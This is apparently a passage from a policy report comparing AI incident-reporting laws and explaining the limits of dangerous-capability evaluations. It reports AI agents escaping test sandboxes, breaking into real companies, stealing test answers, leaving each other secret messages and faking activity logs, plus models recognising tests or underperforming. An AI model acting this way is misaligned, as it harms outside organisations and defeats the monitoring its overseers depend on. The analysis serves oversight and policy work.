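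| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A 72-hour deadline gets reports to the state sooner, but it doesn't make more incidents reportable. It may also make the deception category harder to use, because three days is little time to work out what a model was doing.

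The Illinois audits could matter more. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must be able to see all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. EPA had no such way to discover the PFOA results in DuPont's files. But the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, so a company with a lax framework could still pass.

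### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act also starts with a compute threshold, 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's. But a model that meets it is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can submit evidence that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to convince the Commission.

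The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users. California's law gives nobody that power, so it does not cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold unless the legislature changes the definition.

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drew up in 2025, explains how. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

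Under the Code, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, normally before releasing it. The report includes test results and the reasons the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. As in California, companies define their own levels of unacceptable risk. But the AI Office sees their reasoning and can ask for more, so it can challenge a poorly chosen threshold before any harm occurs.

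The Act's definition of a serious incident still requires harm, but far less than 50 deaths. One death is enough, as is serious harm to health, property or the environment. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, as does a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Signatories to the Code have between 2 and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. They have 5 days if a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a cyberattack.

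These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so there is little enforcement practice so far. It can now demand information and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

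### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Only California's law was in force at the time, and no court has interpreted the states' definition of a critical safety incident. The answers below are therefore an interpretation of the laws' text, and they assume that each model was trained using more than 10^26 operations.

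The state has given a public answer in only one case, OpenAI's. The company was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards off. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

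That is clearly right for the three categories that require harm, since there were no known injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear for deception, because the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. KQED described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

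In late August, after the official had spoken, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the models' agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Falsifying logs looks much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that the incident did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the case for a mandatory report is much stronger than it was on 10 August.

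Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that began in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

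According to Anthropic's first account, Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the break-in with the most serious impact. It attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. It continued after identifying the company as real. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four cases, so none of them fits the deception category well.

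The hardest of Anthropic's cases involves Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the package. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased, because making the real-world setting clearer in reruns did not meaningfully change its behavior. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

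Whether that is a "deceptive technique" depends on whether a model can deceive its developer without trying to, and SB 53 doesn't define deception. Anthropic's finding that the model did not try to evade oversight suggests the answer is no. But Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to reach its current view, and a developer with 15 days, or 72 hours, would have had to decide based on its first impression.

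Meta's case also came from a configuration mistake by Irregular. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service and reportedly altered its internal environment. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, guessing credentials for sites it treated as part of the test (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). It reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Google confirmed the break-ins only in September. Nothing published about Meta's or Google's models suggests that they deceived their developers.

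| Break-in | Reportable in California? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, Hugging Face | Arguably yes, although the state said no in August | "deceptive techniques"; "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| Claude Mythos 5, malicious package | Probably not | "deceptive techniques" |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and the research model | No | No injury, and no known deception |
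| Meta's model | No, on the known facts | The same |
| Gemini, three companies | No, on the known facts | The same |

The answers would be the same under New York and Illinois law, since both states' definitions match California's. If the incidents had been reportable, the difference in deadlines would have mattered. Anthropic identified its first three on 24 July and published them on 30 July, within California's 15 days but after the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois.

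The deception category also applies only to deception "against the frontier developer". If a model hid its actions from Irregular or a government tester while its developer was not watching, the developer could argue that the law didn't apply.

The EU's rules cover more of these cases. Downloading a company's user data, as Opus 4.7 did, could breach data-protection law if the users were in the EU, and breaking into a company looks like the sort of cyberattack the Code is meant to cover. The main obstacle is that the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and several of these models were still unreleased when they broke in.

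OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. It wants developers to monitor for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The word "could" would lower the evidence threshold and might cover Google's case, even though Gemini reportedly took nothing. But the proposal is modeled on the last accident, so a test showing that an unreleased model could help a novice make a biological weapon would still not count as an incident.

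In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling it "entirely foreseeable" and citing poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state did not need an incident report to sue, and according to its own emergency office, OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

### Federal proposals

In early December 2026 the United States still had no general federal duty to disclose catastrophic AI risks. Latham & Watkins reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. In August the White House and leading developers discussed a voluntary framework for cybersecurity testing. Reuters reported that the framework would not cover models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama.

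Some members of Congress want federal testing standards and disclosure obligations for frontier model evaluations. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that the country could not wait for "a more consequential incident" before setting them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlining legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs. It would also let the government block risky training, and might require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mandatory assessments would give developers less room to avoid looking for risks.

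David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic can pay for evaluators and withstand waiting periods more easily than a new rival could, and it supported SB 53. The objection is strongest against a power to block training, which officials could use to protect established companies. It is much weaker against disclosure duties like California's, because most of the work falls on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

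If Congress imposed a weaker disclosure duty and barred states from requiring more, developers might have to disclose less than they do now. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the state can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. Illinois has a similar provision.

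## What dangerous-capability evaluations can show

State laws leave large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so each developer judges whether a model has crossed one largely from its test results. Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they measure something safer and infer the dangerous capability from the result.

### From written questions to controlled trials

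The simplest evaluations are knowledge tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. A computer can mark the answers, so a developer can easily repeat the test on each new version of a model. But experts write the questions, using the correct terms and supplying the relevant details. A beginner whose experiment is failing may not know which details are relevant.

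Agent tasks are harder because the model gets tools and a goal and has to work through many steps by itself. Anthropic describes several such tasks in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards. In two of them, the model designs the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Another tests whether it can get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. These tasks show whether a model can keep to a long plan, but nobody carries out the plan in a laboratory.

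Developers also ask specialists to try to misuse a model and rate the help they get, which is known as red teaming. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for no help beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Specialists can follow leads that no test designer thought of, but their ratings can differ widely. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the result may depend on which experts are chosen.

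None of these methods directly measures uplift, the increase in what a person can do with a model over what they could do without it. A controlled trial measures it by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with AI models got over 17 per cent right, compared with about 5 per cent for those with only the internet. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the share of correct answers rose by a factor of roughly three and a half. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices with models scored 28 per cent and the others 5 per cent.

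### The steps from a score to a harm

Suppose a model scores higher than most virologists on a knowledge test. Someone who treats the score as evidence of a risk of mass death infers that the model has a dangerous capability, that a real attacker could use it, and that an attack would then happen and succeed.

A score is evidence of a capability only if the questions fairly represent the skill and the model did not see the answers during training. To conclude from a low score that the model lacks the skill, the evaluator must also assume that testers brought out its full ability and that it did not hold back because it recognised a test. Safety training makes low scores harder to interpret, because a refusal can look like inability. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, though that version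 still occasionally refused.

A capable model may still be of little use to a particular attacker. The attacker has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the laboratory work by hand. In the red teaming of Mythos 5.1, some of the yields and doses the model supplied proved to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. The attacker must also get past the safeguards on the public version. Even then, the model adds nothing if the attacker can get equally good help elsewhere.

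The last inference depends on things that no test of a model can measure, such as how many people want to kill on this scale and how often the police would stop them. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind estimated the harm in such scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. It called the estimates "highly uncertain" because of the lack of historical and empirical data, and used them to decide which scenarios to prioritise. A developer required to report a probability of catastrophe would rely mainly on this inference, for which it has the weakest evidence.

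Evaluations of cyberattack capabilities leave fewer gaps between test results and real harm. A model can carry out an attack by itself, so it matters much less whether a novice could follow its instructions, and evaluators can build a test network that closely resembles a real one. In 2026, models that their developers were testing broke into real companies' systems, which removed much of the remaining doubt about whether success in tests carries over.

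### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether novices can use the biological information a model provides comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The participants worked in a real laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy.

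Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

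The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent).

Too few people finished for this comparison to be precise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting novices' success by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

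People with models did modestly better on less demanding measures. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the group with models completed each of 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four of the tasks. The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

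Models more than tripled novices' scores on computer-based tasks but made no clear difference to whether novices finished the laboratory work. The two trials used different tasks and people, so the comparison is rough. But Hong and colleagues found some likely reasons for the gap. The models often supplied incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos better show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean.

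The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. But a determined group could spend far longer than eight weeks and might include someone with training.

The results also come from older models. The trial began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the newest models they had tested were about six months old. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models. A developer that had to report within 15 or 30 days could not run a trial like this first, so it would have to rely on quicker, less realistic tests.

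### What a clean record can prove

One verified success is enough to show that a model can do something, but failed attempts only put an upper limit on how often it could succeed. If a model gives no dangerous help in n independent trials, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its rate of giving such help is below about 3/n.

A model that gives no dangerous help in a thousand trials could still have a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of getting that help at least once.

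The bound holds only if the trials are independent. If testers write ten prompts and reword each one a hundred times, they have closer to ten independent trials than a thousand, and ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts the testers used, whereas attackers look for kinds that nobody has tried.

When a model keeps passing difficult tests, the tests don't show the limit of its abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had previously tested had solved. METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound with these tasks and would need more hard ones. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate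 research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

Most evaluations have to support a judgement about whether a model has a capability at all, and that judgement depends partly on how likely people thought the capability was before the test. In an invented example, experts think there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Their test, like the company's in the earlier cost-benefit example, detects the capability 80 per cent of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when it is absent. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would have the capability, and the test would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 models without the capability. Only about 30 per cent of the 135 flagged models would therefore have the capability, compared with 10 of the 865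 models that were not flagged, or about 1.2 per cent.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds that the capability is present by 0.8/0.1, which is 8, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The table shows what the test does to other starting beliefs:

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
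|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

As models improve, they become more likely to have a dangerous capability, so a negative result on the same test gives a developer less reassurance about each new model.

In the earlier example of a billion-dollar accident, a report was worth its cost above a probability of 1 per cent, and a restriction above 25 per cent. If this capability were the danger, a model that started at 5 per cent would still be worth reporting after a negative result, though only just, and a positive result would justify restricting it. But if the test gave false alarms 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, a positive result would raise the probability only to 22 per cent, which is too low to justify the restriction.

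Nobody knows the false-alarm rate of a real evaluation for biological weapons. To measure it, evaluators would need a set of models known to be dangerous or harmless, just as toxicologists can check a new test on known poisons. More tests help only if their errors differ. A second independent positive result would raise the 30 per cent probability that the model is dangerous to 77 per cent, but the increase would be much smaller if both results came from virology tests that reward textbook knowledge.

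### Safeguards for capabilities that nobody had confirmed

Anthropic faced this kind of doubt in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Level 3 (ASL-3) aimed to make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic's previous model had not needed these protections, but that the company had started preparing them because upcoming models were increasingly likely to need them.

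Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established this, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under the weaker ASL-2 standard, according to its joint system card for the two models.

In effect, Anthropic gave itself the burden of persuasion. The rule it followed called for stronger safeguards when there was doubt, just as the strictest rule for the untested shoe spray called for a warning when a study was ambiguous. But Anthropic also judged whether it had met the burden, a decision that an ordinary safety law would leave to a regulator.

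OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution. The model could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI's framework gives a "High" rating to models that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, and OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that this model could. The safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review. Fortune (2025) quoted a staff member as believing it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in August.

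Both companies could justify acting on weak evidence because they were not withdrawing anything from sale. Filters and expert reviews annoy some legitimate users, particularly biologists, but they are much less burdensome than not releasing the model, so the c/b rule justifies them at a lower probability of danger.

Hong and colleagues' trial bears on whether these precautions were needed, because it included Opus 4 and, in the trial's final weeks, GPT-5. It found no clear increase in novices' success rate, but its results did not rule out that the models had more than doubled that rate. Anthropic could not have waited for these results, which came nine months after it released Opus 4.

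These decisions have made the companies' ratings harder to interpret. A "High" rating can mean either that OpenAI found the capability or that it could not rule it out, and an outsider who sees only the rating cannot tell which.

### What the newest system cards claim

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with such potential.

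The question that Anthropic could not settle about Opus 4 is still open for far more capable models. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passed CB-1, and treated it as if it had. Anthropic also said that once it has safeguards for a threshold, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it. This is a reasonable use of staff time, but the public learns less about whether the capability exists.

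When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it decided that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards in place.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, mainly because of how the model worked with experts. Biologists gave it a median score of 2 on the uplift scale, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model the top score of 4. The model made order-of-magnitude errors and rarely produced new ideas. Its early plans were too optimistic, though it readily revised them when users objected.

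In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each working with a specialist in AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two teams included experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from which kind of team, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely closed the expertise gap in this scenario. CB-2 is about replacing world-leading specialists, and this result is much closer to that than a median rating of 2 would suggest. However, the teams only planned a defence on paper, which is much less than developing and using a weapon.

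Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

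Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the CB-2 threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence from an exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the virus scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. But no team has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

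These figures compare what people did with what they or their graders believed would have happened otherwise, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people using models came to think them less helpful over the weeks, while people without models grew more convinced that models would have helped, so at least one group must have been wrong.

Mowshowitz agreed with the CB-2 decision but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have met the threshold. "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", he wrote. He also doubted that this method would detect when a model overcomes these weaknesses. Without a stated cut-off, outsiders can check whether Anthropic ran its tests but not whether it drew the right conclusion.

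Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. *Section 2*, a summary of part of an earlier system card, says that a policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company updated its thresholds for new weapons and for automated AI research in August. These changes make it harder to compare "not crossed" in one system card with the same result a year earlier.

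For AI research, Anthropic did give a number. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. Two months later, Mowshowitz reported a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He rejected Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold. METR's estimate does not show whether the true figure is above or below 2. The conclusion then depends on who has the burden of persuasion, and Anthropic's treatment of CB-1 would suggest assuming that the model had crossed the threshold.

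METR (2026) also tested Mythos 5.2 itself and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. METR was not paid for the work. However, its conclusions drew partly on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

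OpenAI's latest cybersecurity finding is much firmer. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 models "High" in cybersecurity but not "Critical", its top level. OpenAI said those models could find vulnerabilities and parts of an attack, but in tests could not complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical. With the right tools and access, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can discover previously unknown flaws and work out new attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing every stage. OpenAI strengthened the model's protections and released it broadly. It did not need the precautionary language it had used for ChatGPT agent, because it had found that the model had the capability.

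## Why evaluation results can mislead

OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra is hard to dispute, because a model either gets into a well-defended system or doesn't. Most evaluations leave more room for error. The errors can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so a reader who doubts a result also has to work out which way it is likely to be wrong.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. They might give it a web browser, let it attempt a task many times or train it further on similar tasks. Weak elicitation makes risk look too low, because attackers who later make more effort than the testers did will find the model more capable than it appeared in testing.

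Elicitation can have a large effect on evaluation results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work in which METR found that, on certain agent tasks, changes in elicitation mattered much more than changes of model version. METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 model before its 2025 release and expected that more elicitation effort could produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

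A result can also go out of date. Suppose a developer tests a model in March, and in June someone writes software that divides a long task among several copies of it. The model is the same, but the March result no longer describes what people can do with it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can retest it and tighten the safeguards, but one that has published the weights cannot take them back. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers who plan to publish weights do their elicitation testing before release.

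Testers can reduce the error by matching the resources a real attacker would have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they justify their elicitation in this way. It gave one framework 75 per cent on this point. The framework linked elicitation to attackers' resources and listed techniques such as fine-tuning, but left out most details, such as how much computing power the fine-tuning would use.

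### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can make this distinction. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which came from evaluations. The score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation record as more test-like than a random one from real use, so guessing would give 0.5.

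The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat the same company's older ones. Even these newest models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are now several releases old, so current models can probably do better.

These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, assuming they answer honestly, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Li and colleagues cite some evidence on both points. In one set of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs. During Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned the possibility rose from 20 to 80 per cent. Other researchers found that altering the internal signals models use to recognise tests changed their safety-relevant behaviour.

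A model that believes it is being tested may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, which makes risk look too low. It may also behave recklessly because it thinks its actions have no consequences, which could make risk look too high. But testers cannot dismiss bad behaviour just because the model believed it was in a test. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real library while writing that it was in a simulation.

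In capability tests, a model might exploit information about the test to score higher than its abilities warrant, or deliberately underperform.

More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. One method takes a real conversation and has the model under test rewrite the end of it. Li and colleagues found that even after the model had rewritten the last nine messages, models still rated conversations differently depending on which developer's model had written the original. The researchers recommend that developers publish a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results.

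### Tests that are too easy

When models get nearly every question right, a test can no longer distinguish between them. Suppose one model answers 97 questions out of 100 correctly and its successor answers 98. The successor might be only slightly better, or it might be far more useful to an attacker, so a developer who assumes that a small gap in scores means a small difference in ability could understate the risk. A developer who treats any score above 80 as a sign of danger would overstate it, because every new model would be flagged, including those that could not help anyone build a weapon.

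When tests are too easy for a model, outside evaluators can become more dependent on the company they are evaluating. In June 2026, METR's 38 hardest software tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.1, three months later, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on earlier trends, with its own tests only as a supplement.

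When most scores are near the maximum, harder tasks are the obvious remedy, though experts need time to write and check them. Testers can also still learn from how a model fails. For example, METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions and, in an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success.

### Leaked questions and poor substitutes

If test questions and their answers get into a model's training data, the model can answer from memory. Its score then overstates how well it would do on new problems, so risk looks too high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses this problem, along with narrow tests and differences between testing and real use. Published measurements of this leakage in weapons-related tests are hard to find, partly because developers keep many of the questions secret.

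A leaked answer can raise a model's score above its real ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that a developer's evaluation gives only a lower bound on capability, which is true when elicitation is weak but may not be when answers have leaked. A memorised answer can still be dangerous if it is the missing step in making a weapon.

Testers can keep questions private and compare a model's scores on old and newly written ones. If it gets 80 per cent of the old questions right but only 55 per cent of new ones of similar difficulty, a likely explanation is that the old questions leaked. Keeping questions private works only if the model cannot reach the answers, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test questions.

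Even a fair score on new questions can mislead if the task is a poor substitute for the real danger. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) could not publish questions about building weapons of mass destruction, so it multiplied the share of dangerous questions a model answered by its accuracy on harmless ones. A model that answers 90 per cent of dangerous questions and gets 70 per cent of harmless ones right would score 63 per cent. The paper warns that this overstates the danger if models are less accurate on the dangerous questions.

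Computer-based biology tasks may have overstated danger, since novices in the Boston laboratory trial gained much less from AI models than those tasks suggested. A test that stands in for a real attack can also understate danger if it leaves out tools or helpers the attacker would have.

Staff surveys are a common substitute when the danger is that AI will speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on this danger and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey about how people used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and people's difficulty in giving accurate answers. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

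### What a worse test does to the conclusion

In the earlier example of a test for a dangerous capability, suppose weak elicitation halves the detection rate from 80 to 40 per cent. The test then flags only 20 of the 50 models in 1,000 that have the capability, along with the same 95 harmless models. About 17 per cent of the flagged models have the capability, and so do about 3.4 per cent of the models that pass (30 of 885).

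Leaked questions would cause a different error. Suppose detection stays at 80 per cent but false alarms double to 20 per cent:

| Test | Detection | False alarms | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Weak elicitation | 40% | 10% | 17% | 3.4% |
| Leaked questions | 80% | 20% | 17% | 1.3% |

Weak elicitation makes negative results less informative to a greater degree than positive ones. A positive result still more than triples the starting probability of 5 per cent, but a negative result lowers it by only about a third. It would take four independent negative results from the weaker test to give at least as much reassurance as one from the original. Leaked questions make a positive result weaker evidence but hardly affect a negative one. A reader should therefore ask about elicitation when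 a model passes and about leaks when a test flags it.

In the example of the billion-dollar accident, neither of the worse tests could change the regulator's decision. Both possible results of each test fall between the thresholds for a report (1 per cent) and a restriction (25 per cent), so the regulator would want a report and leave the model on sale either way.

### When the developer marks its own work

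Developers design, run and report most of these tests, and they can bias the results without falsifying anything. Staff may stop improving the prompts when a score is comfortably below the company's threshold, and may look for leaked answers or marking errors when it is surprisingly high. Each decision can be reasonable, but together they make risk look lower. The maker of the untested shoe spray had a similar advantage when it could choose its own rats and doses.

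Developers know their models best, and they do publish unwelcome results, but readers have difficulty telling whether a developer searched thoroughly for problems or only as far as was convenient. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader would not have learned this from Anthropic's public report alone.

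### What outside evaluators can see

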